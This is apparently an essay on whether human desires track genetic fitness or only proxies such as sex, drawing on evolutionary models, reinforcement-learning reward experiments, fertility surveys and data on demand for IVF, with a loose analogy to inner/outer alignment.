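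The evidence best fits a middle position, in which genes can make an abstract thing desirable when a brain can learn what that thing is from reliable cues. Long-tailed tits, for example, learn their relatives' calls in the nest. Human parents have plenty of cues to which children are theirs, including pregnancy, birth and nursing, but people would have had no comparable cues to the frequency of a gene.

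### Likings that correct mistaken beliefs

Economists have approached the same question by asking which desires would best serve an imperfectly informed agent. In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, an agent accepts or rejects a single opportunity, such as a meal. Its chance of reproductive success is *p* if it accepts and *q* if it rejects. It can't observe *p* or *q*, but it receives a signal about each and converts both signals into estimates by the same rule. Using one rule for both represents the fact that nobody is born with a correct understanding of every situation.

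The agent gets a utility of 1 from success and a utility of *y* from the act of accepting, whatever happens afterward. If *y* is zero, it eats only because it thinks that eating will help it succeed. If *y* is positive, it also likes eating for its own sake. Let Δ be the true advantage of accepting, *p* − *q*, and let δ be the agent's estimate of that advantage. The agent accepts whenever *y* + δ is greater than zero, and the best value of *y* satisfies

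E[Δ | δ = −*y*] = 0

In words, the two choices should be equally good on average whenever the agent is indifferent between them. If the agent's estimates already meet this condition when *y* is zero, a liking for the act can't improve its decisions. Otherwise, selection will favor some liking for the act or aversion to it.

One of the paper's examples shows the size of the effect. Suppose *p* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 and the agent perceives it perfectly, while *q* is always 1/3 but the agent's impression of it is pure noise, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An agent with no liking for the act succeeds half the time. When its impressions of *p* and *q* are equal, *p* averages 1/2, so accepting would be better by 1/6 on average. The best value of *y*, 1/3, raises the success rate to about 52.5%, compared with 55.6% for an agent that knows both chances exactly.

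So a liking makes up for a mistake, and its strength needn't match the importance of what the agent likes. Samuelson and Swinkels point out that people would need no separate taste for courtship if they enjoyed sex and knew that courtship led to it. At the other extreme, we can hardly go more than a few seconds without blinking, presumably because our ancestors almost never had good reason to think they should.

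The model can also explain why temptation is stronger when its object is nearby. A hunter may judge the dangers of a particular hunt quite well. His belief that he can safely skip a meal is less trustworthy, because a famine can follow many years of plenty. Selection should therefore make him rely on his beliefs when deciding whether to hunt, but make a steak in front of him hard to refuse. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that sexual desire works similarly, influencing people more in the heat of the moment than when they plan their social lives.

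In the model, selection adds desires for food and sex without replacing the desire for descendants. Agents always value success itself, and an agent that didn't would do strictly worse. But the model assumes that agents have beliefs about success, so we can't use it to determine whether our ancestors had useful ones. Also, its usual example of success is surviving long enough to reproduce, which people could want without caring about descendants.

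Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, a preliminary draft, divide the relevant information differently. Some facts stay the same over evolutionary time, such as the value of fatty food, and selection can build a response to them into what people like. Other facts are local, such as where the prey is today, and only the individual can discover them. If people were born knowing the constant facts, they could simply want offspring and choose well. Since they aren't, Rayo and Robson show that under certain conditions the following desires lead to the best possible choices:

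utility = offspring + a built-in liking for certain actions

A person with these desires would give up some expected offspring for more food. Here too, the person still values offspring. However, Rayo and Robson note that other ways of dividing up utility also work. Because the number of offspring depends on people's actions and circumstances, desires about those could produce the same choices without any desire for offspring. The result therefore permits partial internalization but doesn't require it.

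### An illustration: how far to trust one's own estimates

A calculation with invented numbers shows when a desire for fitness itself would be useful. Suppose selection has made an agent's taste for each kind of food match that food's average effect on fitness. The effects of individual meals differ from this average with a variance of 1. The agent estimates each difference, and its estimate equals the true difference plus independent random noise. The agent doesn't correct for the noise, so selection can improve its choices only by changing how much it cares about these estimates.

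If the agent gives its estimates a weight of *w* and the noise has variance *N*, its average squared error is (1 − *w*)² + *w*²*N*. The error is smallest when *w* = 1/(1 + *N*).

| Noise variance | Best weight | Error at the best weight | Error if it ignores its estimates | Error if it trusts them fully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.25 |

With very noisy estimates, an agent that relied fully on its own estimates of what was good for its fitness would do far worse than one that followed its tastes and never thought about fitness. Giving the estimates their best weight of 0.1 is only slightly better than ignoring them, so if thinking about fitness took appreciable time or energy, selection would probably favor agents that didn't do it. With accurate estimates, ignoring them makes the error five times as large, so selection would strongly favor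 an agent that cared about fitness directly.

The low weight on fitness corrects for the agent's overconfidence in its estimates. An agent that knew how noisy its estimates were could discount them itself and safely give fitness full weight. Rayo and Robson's examples also show that the influence of built-in information depends on how precise it is compared with what the individual knows.

### Searching for the best rewards

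Computer experiments can test whether agents do better when they are rewarded for something other than what they are selected for. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, used programs that learn by trying actions and repeating those that bring reward. The researchers defined fitness as the amount of food an agent ate in its lifetime, then searched many possible reward schemes for the one whose agents had the highest fitness.

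In one experiment, agents lived on a small grid with two boxes, whose positions differed from one lifetime to the next. Closed boxes held food, but the food escaped unless the agent ate it immediately after opening the box. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first half of each agent's life. Of the 54,000 reward schemes tested, the best one rewarded eating but also made opening a box more rewarding than other things a hungry agent could do. Agents with this scheme opened the empty boxes, learned the way between them, and were ready when food appeared. Agents rewarded only for eating mostly waited beside a single box. Some other schemes made agents so keen on opening boxes that they neglected to eat.

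The other experiment produced a larger difference. A simulated bird looked for worms at the ends of three corridors. After it ate one, another appeared at the end of a different corridor, and the bird couldn't see it without going there. The bird planned its moves, but its model of the world was built on the false assumption that it needed to know only what it could currently observe.

| What the bird found rewarding | Average worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
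|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| Nothing (it moved at random) | 60.5 |
| Eating, plus actions it hadn't tried recently | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for eating kept expecting worms where it had found them before, and usually got stuck. The best reward scheme weighted trying neglected actions nearly seven times as heavily as eating.

The search included the option of rewarding fitness alone, so the best scheme was bound to do at least as well as that. The more informative results are the size of the gap and its cause. Singh and colleagues attribute the gap to the agents' limitations, such as short lives and a faulty model of the world. With enough time in a stable environment, and a learning method guaranteed to find the best behavior, a simple reward for fitness would work just as well. The best schemes also kept a reward for eating, which was the outer objective in these worlds. The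 successful agents had therefore partly internalized that objective, although it helped that each gain in fitness was immediate and easy to detect.

In *Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (1991), Ackley and Littman let rewards evolve through simulated births and deaths. Each artificial creature inherited one neural network that scored how good its situation was and another that selected its actions. The first network stayed fixed for life, and its scores served as rewards for training the second. Populations that both evolved and learned tended to last longer than those that did only one. So useful rewards can evolve in creatures that have no representation of reproduction.

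### When selection would favor wanting the objective

Together, these models suggest that selection favors direct concern for the objective when an agent can recognize it, can predict fairly accurately how its choices will affect it, and faces situations too varied for fixed tastes to handle. Small genetic changes must also be able to produce that concern, and selection needs enough time to produce it. Inclusive fitness as biologists define it fails most of these conditions for our ancestors, who couldn't recognize it and could rarely predict what would increase it.

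By contrast, few things can have been more reliably linked to genetic success than a surviving child, and parents could see whether a child was hungry, sick or in danger. Threats to children were also so varied that a parent who cared about the child and thought about what to do would often protect it better than one with a fixed list of responses. So there are good theoretical reasons to expect people to value their living children for their own sake. Valuing children is closer to valuing gene copies than valuing sex is.

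It is less clear that selection would favor a strong desire for children who don't exist yet. If sex usually led to births and parents usually became attached to their babies, a separate desire for children would have changed little. It would have mattered when people had some control over the outcome, for example in deciding whether to marry, when to abstain from sex, or whether to raise a newborn in a bad year. The more often our ancestors faced such choices, the stronger we should expect the desire for children to be today.

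## Wanting children as distinct from wanting sex

One well-known account implies that our ancestors had little need to want children in advance. In *The Moral Animal*, a popular book on evolutionary psychology, Robert Wright writes that "we are designed to love sex and then to love the consequences," which people need not foresee that they will love. He argues that selection did not rely mainly on a strong, conscious wish for children to get people to reproduce. On his account, this worked until contraceptives arrived. The economist Bryan Caplan quotes the passage on the blog Econlib to dispute it.

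Many evolutionary psychologists hold a similar view, according to *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*. They think human minds evolved to strive for sex and status rather than for a particular family size, and that two centuries have not been long enough for them to adapt to market economies and efficient contraceptives. The article notes that there is almost no theoretical work on falling birth rates from this perspective.

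### What contraception shows

Contraception is a proxy-only test because it lets people have sex, the proxy, without having children. People readily use it, which shows that they value sex for its own sake and don't want as many children as they could have. Someone who cared only about descendants would rarely use contraceptives, perhaps to space births so that each child got enough care.

People who use contraception can still want children. The pill is used by a student who hopes to have children at thirty, a mother of three who wants no more, and a woman who never wants any, and only the last has rejected reproduction altogether. One reader of Caplan's post asks why so many people use contraception if there is a grand desire for hordes of children. The reader calls this revealed preference, meaning what people's choices, rather than their statements, show that they want. Contraceptive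 use is good evidence against a desire for hordes of children, but weak evidence against a desire for two.

We can learn more from what people do once contraception has made children optional. According to *Life satisfaction favors reproduction*, having a child is generally a couple's decision where contraceptives are common. If people wanted only sex, and came to love babies only after they were born, nearly all first births would now be accidents, and there would be fewer of them as contraceptives improved. In *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, the blogger dynomight imagines a world in which people invented birth control and then stopped having babies, and points out that ours is very far from that.

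First children are the best test of Wright's account, because a couple with no children can't be acting on the experience of having one. Later children fit the account easily, since the parents already know what they would be getting. The statistician Gelman, in *Do women want more children than they end up having?*, gives the example of a couple who plan to have two children, find the second one adorable and decide to try for a third.

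A researcher who commented on Gelman's post puts unintended pregnancies at nearly half of all pregnancies in the United States, so we can't treat every birth as a choice. But "unintended" includes pregnancies that came too early for people who did want a child, and another commenter guesses that most are of this kind. So to find out whether people want children, it helps to ask them as well as count births.

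### Births, plans and ideals

American women had 3,606,400 babies in 2025, according to provisional official figures in *Births* (Hamilton, Osterman and Gregory, 2026). That is 53.1 births per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44, 1% fewer than in 2024. A woman who had children at that rate throughout those thirty years would have about 1.6, but a population needs about 2.1 per woman to replace itself. *Fears and desires* cites an average of 1.43 children per woman in 2023 across the mostly rich countries of the OECD. It also cites official figures for Türkiye, where the rate fell from 2.38 in 2001 to 1.48 in 2024.

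How this compares with what people want depends on the question asked. *‘They are my future’*, a study of women with disabilities in Ghana, uses Miller's distinction between desires and intentions. A desire is what someone wishes for, and it does not usually lead to action until the person has considered the circumstances and made a decision.

Two American surveys show the difference between ideal and planned family size. Gallup's *Americans' Ideal Family Size Remains Above Two Children* reports a July 2025 poll about ideals. Pew Research Center's *U.S. adults in their 20s and 30s plan to have fewer children* uses a government survey to count the children people already have plus any more they intend to have.

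| Measure | Who | Average number of children | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal for a family | US adults, 2025 | 2.7 | Gallup |
| Had or planned | US adults aged 20–39, 2012 | 2.3 | Pew Research Center |
| Had or planned | US adults aged 20–39, 2023 | 1.8 | Pew Research Center |
| Births at the current rate | US women, 2025 | about 1.6 | calculated from Hamilton and colleagues |

The highest number is the least informative about what people want for themselves. The poll's question, which Gallup (2023) published with an earlier round, is about the ideal number of children "for a family to have", so someone who wants none can sensibly answer two. Only 2% of respondents said the ideal family has no children, though far more than 2% of adults want none. The answers do suggest that the wish for children has an upper limit. The question doesn't mention costs, yet 40% chose two children, 27% chose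 three and only 4% chose five or more.

The figures for plans better reflect desire, because the survey asked people whether they intended to have children and how many. In 2023, 76% of men and 77% of women in their twenties and thirties had at least one child or planned to. So most people want children even when they can have sex without having them, contrary to the literal version of Wright's account. But the share was about nine in ten in 2012, and among women aged 20 to 24 it fell from 93% to 66% between 2012 and 2023.

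People also tend to end up with fewer children than they planned. In 2002, women in their early twenties had or planned 2.4 children on average. By 2023, women of the same generation, then in their early forties, had given birth to an average of 1.9. Individual plans are less reliable than these averages suggest. A reader of Gelman's post quotes a study by the demographers Morgan and Rackin that followed the same people over time. Only 43% of the women had exactly as many children at 45 as they had intended at 24. Some had more and others had fewer, so many of the errors canceled out in the average.

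The gap between wishes and births also exists outside the United States. UNFPA (2025), the United Nations population agency, surveyed some 14,000 people in 14 countries. About one in five said they would not have the number of children they wanted, and most of those expected to have fewer or none. UN News (2025) reports that economic barriers were the most common reason, at 39%.

A wish for children can be sincere even if the person doesn't act on it. One of Gelman's readers says he would like a third child but would rather spend the money on a house for the family he has. His choice shows that he wants the house more, but he may still sincerely want another child. Another reader argues that choices reveal preferences only when people know what they are choosing. People who buy a cheap pen that breaks after a few sentences have not shown that they like bad pens. Similarly, a couple who put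 off having children because they overestimate how long they will stay fertile have not chosen to be childless.

### Adults who want none

Verasight's *Roughly a quarter of Americans say they're childfree by choice* (2026) reports a May 2026 survey of 1,000 American adults. 23% said they were "childfree", defined in the question as never having raised children of any kind and not wanting to. Another 10% had no children yet but wanted them, and 8% were unsure.

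The share seems to be growing. ScienceBlog's *The Number of US Nonparents Who Never Want Children Is Growing* reports Michigan State University research in which the share of American nonparents who never want children rose from 14% in 2002 to 29% in 2023. These percentages exclude parents, so they are not comparable with Verasight's.

In the most detailed survey of reasons for not having children, *The Experiences of U.S. Adults Who Don't Have Children*, Minkin, Horowitz and Aragão (2024) questioned 2,542 childless people aged 50 or over and 770 younger ones who said they were unlikely to have children. Among the older group, 38% had wanted children at some time, 32% never had, and 25% had not been sure. Their most common major reason for not having children was that it "just never happened" (39%). In the younger group, 57% gave simply not wanting children as a major reason, ahead of wanting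 to focus on other things (44%) and being unable to afford a child (36%). Only 20% cited not really liking children.

Many adults evidently feel little or no desire to have children, even though most of them don't dislike children. If the desire were as universal as hunger, and people went without children only because of the cost, we would expect fewer to say they never wanted any. The desire could still have evolved, since an evolved desire can vary a good deal between people, as sexual desire does.

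### Longing for a baby

Some people feel a sudden, almost physical longing for a baby, popularly called baby fever. Brase and Brase (2012), in *Emotional Regulation of Fertility Decision Making*, studied it in 337 undergraduates and 853 people recruited online. They asked how often people felt this longing and found that the sexes differed, separately from any difference in their desire for sex. *Ga ga for goo goo* (2011), a Kansas State University press release about the work, reports that women desired a child more often than they desired sex, while men desired sex more often. If longing for a baby were only a side effect of wanting sex, we would expect the two to rise and fall together.

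The Brases' questionnaire, the Attitude towards Babies Scale (ABS), has 24 statements. Ten are about pleasant contact, such as "Seeing pregnant women makes me want to have a baby." Eight are about unpleasant things such as crying, tantrums and diapers, and six are about costs to career, money and freedom. People's answers clustered into these three groups, and some people scored high on both the pleasant and the unpleasant statements and felt torn. But in all the pleasant statements, something prompts the longing, so the scale can't measure whether people would want babies without a prompt.

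Finnish researchers have asked the general population similar questions. Bet On It's *Baby Fever* describes a survey of 1,560 Finns on whether they had ever strongly wished for a child of their own. More than two thirds of women in their twenties had, compared with fewer than half of the men. Among people in their thirties, 14% of women and 30% of men said they never had. Gary Brase told Live Science that women desire a child less often as they get older and have children, whereas men tend to desire one more often.

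Longing for a child doesn't always come before the decision to have one. In *Baby longing and men's reproductive motivation* (Rotkirch, Basten and colleagues, 2012), about a third of Finnish men said they did not feel it until they were already trying for a child. For them, the decision may have caused the longing. Men's longing also led to a child less often than women's did.

Rotkirch (2026), in *Think about it all the time*, reviews later surveys by the Family Federation of Finland, where she works. About one in seven respondents first felt baby fever when falling in love or in a steady relationship, and about as many when a friend or relative had a child. Others first felt it in their youth or in no particular situation. The share who had ever felt it was much lower in 2023 than in 2007, while childlessness rose steeply. So the longing is real and common, but apparently not felt equally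 by every generation.

### Four explanations

There are four possible explanations for why people want children before they have any, and they lead to different predictions. People may have an evolved desire for children as such. Or they may have an evolved response to infants, such as tenderness, and want a child because they foresee enjoying one. They may also have learned the wish from their culture, or want children for practical benefits such as support in old age.

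| Explanation | Childless adults | People who rarely meet babies | Societies where norms have weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved desire for children | Many want children before caring for any | They want children nearly as much as others do | The desire survives, though other wants may outweigh it |
| Evolved response to infants, which people anticipate | Those who enjoy other people's babies want children most | They have little wish for children | The desire survives where people still meet babies |
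| Cultural norms | They want children if people around them expect it | Contact matters only if it conveys a norm | The desire fades with the norms |
| Practical benefits | Those with no other security want children most | Contact makes no difference | The desire fades only if the benefits do |

Practical benefits can't explain much of the desire for children in rich countries today. Most of the childless Americans whom Minkin and colleagues surveyed said that not having children made it easier to save and to afford what they wanted. Most also thought that parents have an easier time finding someone to care for them in old age. But 26% of the childless people over 50 often worried about who would care for them, compared with 20% of parents, a small difference given how much children cost. Three quarters of young Americans plan to have children, far more than would if people mainly wanted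 them for care in old age. Practical benefits may explain more where there are no pensions, or in earlier centuries.

Cultural norms are more plausible, because women's plans changed much too fast between 2012 and 2023 for genes to be the cause. Rotkirch also cites studies showing that births spread through social networks, with people more likely to have a child after their siblings, friends or colleagues did. She argues that non-religious institutions have favored small families and late births for the last 50 years, and that people now talk a good deal on social media about what motherhood does to a woman's body and freedom. dynomight thinks culture is a large part of why people still have children, and expects that someone who grew up where babies were considered gauche would want them less.

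Gary Brase says his results gave little support to the idea that gender roles are a major cause of baby fever. But his participants were students and internet users with broadly similar upbringings, so the results can't show how people raised very differently would feel. Few of the childless over-50s in the Pew survey said they had frequently felt pressure to have children, although norms can shape what people want without their feeling pressured. Many people still plan to have children now that the norms are weaker, which is better evidence against a purely cultural explanation. But the norms haven't disappeared, so we don't know how far the desire would fall without them.

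Caplan looks for evidence in the other direction, from a time when the norms were strong. In Genesis, God promises Abraham descendants as numerous as the stars, and similar promises and threats recur throughout the Bible. Caplan argues that a crude Darwinian would expect people to attribute exactly these words to God. The promise is also for many descendants rather than for a baby to cuddle, so it is closer to selection's objective than most of what modern surveys measure. His readers offer other interpretations. A warlike people may want to be numerous even if its members don't individually want the work of raising children, and the early books of the Bible barely mention any immortality other than through one's descendants. The promise in Genesis also includes victory over enemies, which is a reason to want descendants as a means to an end.

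The hardest possibilities to tell apart are an evolved desire for children and an evolved response to infants that people anticipate. People clearly do anticipate it. An article from the Institute for Family Studies reports that people tend to expect a first or another child to make them happier, and that childless adults of the usual age for having children believe this especially strongly. Wright's phrase "not necessarily to anticipate" leaves room for this, since people clever enough to learn from watching their friends with babies could work out that they would love their own.

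Contact with babies also affects the desire for children. In an American experiment that Rotkirch describes, young adults who saw appealing pictures of parents with children reported a stronger longing for a baby than control groups did, largely because the pictures made them feel empathy. In *Reported maternal tendencies predict the reward value of infant facial cuteness*, Hahn, DeBruine and Jones (2015) found that cute infant faces were more rewarding to women who reported more interest in infants. According to Discover's *The Women Who Stare at Babies*, these women were no better than others at telling which babies were cute, and none of them had children. So the response to infants exists before parenthood and is stronger in some people than in others.

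We would expect all of this if people wanted children because they foresaw enjoying them, but also if they had an evolved desire that responds to signs of a good time to have a child. A friend's healthy baby would be one such sign, since it suggests that people in similar circumstances can cope. Rotkirch takes the second view and cites a Finnish study of parents born between 1960 and 1980. People whose parents or siblings had died had their first child earlier, while those who stood to lose more income had theirs later. But her version is hard to refute because, as she acknowledges, a single event such as a pandemic could suppress, hasten or delay births.

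The cleanest test would study people who had never met a baby, but there are hardly any. The next best test would compare adults who grew up around many infants with adults who grew up around few, or follow a city as births become rarer. Rotkirch writes that, as far as she knows, nobody has investigated changes in exposure to babies in an urban setting. McAllister, Pepper and colleagues (2016) conclude in *The evolved psychological mechanisms of fertility motivation* that the psychology of decisions about having children is poorly understood, and that most research only finds correlations. The few experiments have rarely included people outside rich Western societies.

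The choice between the two explanations doesn't make much difference to internalization. Someone who wants a child because she expects to love it may want the child itself, not the pleasant feeling. A reader of dynomight's post says that most people accept having the sensations of sex without children, but would be disturbed by a pill that gave them the feelings of parenthood without a child. This is only an impression, but if it is right, people who expect to love a child want the child itself. On either explanation, they want babies or children, which are proxies for the spread of their genes. Whether they also care about the genetic link is a separate question.

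### Whether ancestors knew where babies come from

A desire for children can lead people to have more of them only if they know that sex causes pregnancy. People who wrote about Abraham's "seed" connected sex with descendants, and anyone who breeds livestock has to know that females kept apart from males don't have young. People have therefore known this since herding began, roughly ten thousand years ago. There are no records from before then. The evidence was confusing for hunter-gatherers, because most sex doesn't lead to pregnancy and a pregnancy takes weeks to show. But they could have noticed that women who had never had sex never gave birth.

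If earlier people did not know that sex causes pregnancy, a wish for a baby could not have led them to have sex, and selection would have had to work through the desire for sex itself. Selection could also have affected the timing of births without anyone's knowledge. Rotkirch gives the example of women with very little body fat, who stop menstruating and so avoid pregnancy when food is scarce. A conscious desire for children was less necessary the more the body regulated reproduction by itself.

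Even if people didn't know that sex causes pregnancy, a desire for children could have been useful once a woman was visibly pregnant. It could have made her partner more likely to stay and provide food, and both parents more willing to raise the baby. Rotkirch and colleagues suggest that men's longing for children may help to keep a couple trying for a pregnancy and to prepare the man for fatherhood. Only the first requires knowing what causes pregnancy, since a man can prepare for fatherhood once he notices that a baby is on the way. Selection therefore had much longer to make people welcome a coming child than we can be sure it had to make them try to conceive one.

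## Demand for fertility treatment

Most couples who go to a fertility clinic have been having sex for a year or more without a pregnancy. If people wanted only sex, infertility would benefit them by making contraception unnecessary. *The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment* cites the demand for in vitro fertilization (IVF) as evidence that human desires are fairly well aligned with spreading human genes. Whether the demand supports this conclusion depends on how many people seek treatment, what they give up for it, and what else they might hope to get from it.

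### What treatment involves

*The Economics of Infertility* (Bögl, Moshfegh and colleagues, 2024) used Swedish national records to follow childless women who sought treatment between 2006 and 2019. About 60% of them started with a mild treatment, either drugs that regulate ovulation or insemination, in which a doctor places sperm in the womb. More than a third of these women later moved on to IVF, which the other women had used from the start.

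In an IVF cycle, a woman takes hormones, mostly by injection, so that her ovaries ripen several eggs at once. A doctor removes the eggs in a minor operation, and laboratory staff combine them with sperm. A few days later, the doctor transfers an embryo to her womb, or the clinic freezes it for later. Many attempts fail. According to an article in The New Atlantis, only about half of fertilized eggs reach the blastocyst stage, roughly five days after fertilization.

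Older women go through the same injections and operation as younger women, but their chance of success is much lower. The British fertility regulator's *Fertility treatment 2024* (HFEA, 2026) reports that 38% of embryos transferred to patients aged 18 to 34 led to a birth, compared with 8% for patients aged 43 and 44. American clinics count births per egg retrieval, which gives higher numbers for young women because one retrieval can produce several embryos. The Society for Assisted Reproductive Technology's *National Summary Report 2023* (SART, 2025) reports about 53 births per 100 planned retrievals for women under 35 and about 4 for women over 42.

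Treatment is also expensive. In 2010, Swedish clinics charged about $3,250 per cycle (in 2022 dollars), and a woman typically needs two or three cycles for one birth. American prices have long been higher. Harvard Magazine's *The Baby Business* reports prices of up to $14,000 per cycle in the mid-2000s.

### How many people use it

American clinics carried out 449,772 IVF cycles in 2024, according to SART's *For the First Time, More Than 100,000 Babies Born Through IVF* (2026). Only about 22% of these cycles led to a birth, partly because many patients were storing eggs or embryos for later. HealthDay's *Fertility rate decreased 1 percent from 2023 to 2024* (2025) puts total American births that year at 3,628,934, so IVF accounted for nearly 3% of them.

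Fertility treatment is far more common in Denmark. CPH Post's *Fertility failings* (2020) reports that more than a tenth of the children born there in 2019 followed fertility treatment, and a more recent headline from the Danish broadcaster DR, *Mere end hvert syvende barn kommer nu til verden efter fertilitetsbehandling*, puts the share at more than one in seven. These figures include insemination as well as IVF. In the 2018 figures that Lemmen, Povlsen and Kirk (2019) compiled for the Danish Fertility Society, insemination accounted for about a third of the children. Including insemination makes Denmark hard to compare with other countries, but it doesn't weaken the evidence about motives, because insemination, like IVF, doesn't involve sex.

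UNSW's *Total IVF births soar to more than 13 million* reports an estimate that 10 to 13 million IVF babies were born worldwide in the 40 years after the first one in 1978. One is now born every 35 seconds, or about 900,000 a year.

| Place | Year | Babies | Share of all births | Treatments counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2024 | 100,158 | 2.8% | IVF |
| United Kingdom | 2024 | about 21,400 | 3.2% | IVF |
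| Denmark | 2019 | 6,429 | 10.5% | IVF and insemination |
| World | current rate | about 900,000 a year | under 1% | mainly IVF |

The British share was under 1.4% in 2004. Clinics have become better at producing births, with the birth rate per embryo rising from 20% to 30% in the last ten years, and people who start trying for a family later are more likely to need help. So the growth since then doesn't mean people want children more than they used to.

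### What happens when the price changes

Use of fertility treatment varies greatly with its cost. *Halving fertility treatment costs could more than double births* (2026), a press release from the European Society of Human Reproduction and Embryology, describes a comparison of 22 countries and regions. Patients' out-of-pocket cost per baby ranged from 13% of a median household's yearly income in Israel to 825% in most of Africa. Treatment produced nearly 12% of births where it was cheap, as in South Korea and Spain, but only 0.2% to 0.4% in Brazil, India and Southeast Asia. On average, a country where treatment cost half as much had 2.67 times as many births from it.

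Countries with cheap treatment differ from the others in many ways, such as how late women have children, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of a lower price. Its lead author also works for a company that automates IVF laboratories. Bögl and colleagues had a better test, based on a rule of Swedish public insurance. The insurance covered three cycles for childless women, but only up to an age limit that varied between 36 and 39 by region and year. A woman just under the limit paid at most about $327 for a typical course of treatment, while a woman just over it paid about $8,775, or 18% of an average couple's yearly disposable income. The two women were otherwise much alike, and because waiting lists usually ran from three to twelve months, nobody could be sure of starting in time.

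The share of childless women starting IVF each month halved, from about 24 in every 10,000 just before the limit to about 12 just after it, and births fell in proportion. The price had risen nearly 27-fold. If the international pattern reflected the effect of price alone, a rise that large would have made treatment about a hundred times rarer.

Half is still a large drop. Some patients didn't have the money, though many others may not have wanted a child very badly. Among women with below-average incomes, the loss of coverage eliminated about 70% of the IVF births that would otherwise have occurred, compared with 21% among women with above-average incomes. Bögl and colleagues point out that raising a child in Sweden costs parents about $135,000 over 18 years, so paying for IVF adds only about 6%. It would be odd for a couple willing to spend that much to refuse to pay 6% more, unless they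 couldn't raise the money all at once. The researchers estimate that difficulty raising the money explains about a third of the drop among the poorest tenth of women, assuming that rich and poor otherwise respond to price in the same way.

They also estimate that couples would pay at most about $16,700, or a third of a year's disposable income, for a 40% chance of a child. This estimate is less solid than the other results because it extends a straight line from two observed prices to the price at which nobody would start treatment. The keenest couples might well pay more. Observed behavior does show that about half of those who would have started almost free treatment were willing and able to give up roughly two months' income for it. In Britain, too, the National Health Service paid for only 28% of IVF cycles in 2024, and patients presumably paid for most of the rest themselves.

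### People who want a child and don't have one

Another way to measure a desire is to see what happens to people when it goes unmet. Bögl and colleagues studied only women who had started fertility treatment and conceived within three years, because many childless people never wanted children. About 80% of these first pregnancies led to a live birth, and the rest ended in miscarriage or stillbirth. Pregnancy loss is largely a matter of chance, and the two groups' use of psychiatric drugs had followed similar trends until then. Most women who lost the pregnancy had a child later, but on average they were 33 percentage points less likely to have one than women whose first pregnancy led to a live birth.

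Before conceiving, about 25% of the women had at some time taken medication for depression or anxiety. Losing the first pregnancy raised this share by 4 points in the long run. The researchers' estimate of a 48% increase assumes that the whole rise came from the women who stayed childless, which would make it about 12 points for them. A graph in NBER's *Effects of Insurance Coverage on Infertility Treatments, Childbearing, and Wellbeing* (2024), a summary of the study, compares the groups directly and shows a smaller gap of about 7.5 points, or 30% of the starting level, for women who had no birth within five years.

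The larger figure may be too high, since losing a pregnancy can cause lasting distress even in women who go on to have a child. But miscarriage can't explain the whole effect, because the researchers got broadly similar results when they compared women who conceived within three months of starting treatment with women who did not. The childless women's use of antibiotics was no higher in the long run, so they weren't simply buying more medicine of every kind.

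Ten years after the lost pregnancy, about 30% of the married couples who remained childless had divorced, compared with 20% of couples whose first pregnancy succeeded. The study's estimate of the effect is smaller, at 6 percentage points. The women's partners also took more psychiatric medication, and neither partner earned more in the long run from remaining childless.

These people had never met the child they wanted, so their distress can't come from an attachment that forms after birth. This is a problem for Robert Wright's view that selection had little need to make people want children in advance. However, the results cover only people who wanted a child enough to seek treatment. Some of their distress may also come from the treatment itself, the collapse of long-held plans, or other people's expectations.

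### Stopping, never starting, and having enough

Some patients stop even when more treatment would cost them very little. Two years after their first treatment, about 14% of the Swedish women had tried only mild treatment and had no child. After eight years, nearly 75% had given birth and 15% had tried IVF without success, which leaves about a tenth who had done neither. Some of this tenth had probably separated, passed the age limit or heard from a doctor that IVF was unlikely to work, so the share who turned down nearly free IVF must be smaller. But the 15% must include women who stopped after one or two cycles when they could have had a third.

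Others stop after one child, and the demographer Peter Fallesen says some do so because treatment can be mentally and physically hard. He is quoted in Jyllands-Posten's *På 16 år er der kommet ti procent flere enebørn i Danmark* (2026), an article about the growing number of only children in Denmark. Money used to be a reason too, but since 2024 Danes have been entitled to six free attempts for a first and second child if doctors think the chances are reasonable. The government now proposes free treatment for as many children as people want. If parliament agrees, Denmark will be an unusually good place to test how many children patients want when price hardly matters.

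Few fertility patients are likely to want many children. B.T.'s *Unge drømmer om en børneflok men noget spænder ben* (2026) reports a survey of about 30,000 young Danes in which eight in ten wanted to become parents, preferably of two or three children. Patients have no obvious reason to want more, and they often have less time to have children. The average British patient is nearly 35 when she starts IVF, so one or two children is a more realistic aim.

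Frozen embryos are more direct evidence that the desire has a limit. The New Atlantis cites estimates of half a million to a million in storage in the United States. Some are being kept for another attempt at pregnancy, but clinics eventually discard others or give them to researchers. The patients have already been through the injections and the operation, and each embryo offers a fair chance of another child. Having that child would still mean a pregnancy and many years of work, which explains why sensible parents decline, but someone with an unlimited desire for descendants would often accept both.

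Infertile people who never go to a clinic are harder to interpret. The World Health Organization estimates that infertility affects as many as one in six people worldwide, far more than ever have IVF. In much of the world they couldn't pay for it. *Estimating the Fiscal Value of Children Conceived from Assisted Reproduction Technology* (Connolly, 2025) cites a survey in which only 53% of countries reported any financial support for treatment. Some people also object to IVF on principle, and America's largest Protestant denomination voted to oppose it in 2024. A believer who stays childless for this reason may want a child very much but care more about that principle.

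Sweden would be a better place to look for infertile people who don't mind being infertile, since mild treatment there is cheap and easy to get. But Bögl and colleagues identify infertility by the purchase of fertility drugs, so their count leaves out anyone who never sought help. They estimate that one woman in eight will seek treatment for a first child at some point. Without knowing how many others had the same difficulty and didn't seek treatment, we can't say what share of people would go to a clinic if they needed to in order to have a child.

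### Other reasons to want treatment

Some patients must seek fertility treatment mainly because their partner wants a child, but the partner's desire still needs explaining. A partner's desire also can't explain why single people seek treatment. The number of single IVF patients in Britain rose from 1,100 in 2014 to 3,700 in 2024, and in Denmark single women had 767 of the 6,429 children born after treatment in 2019.

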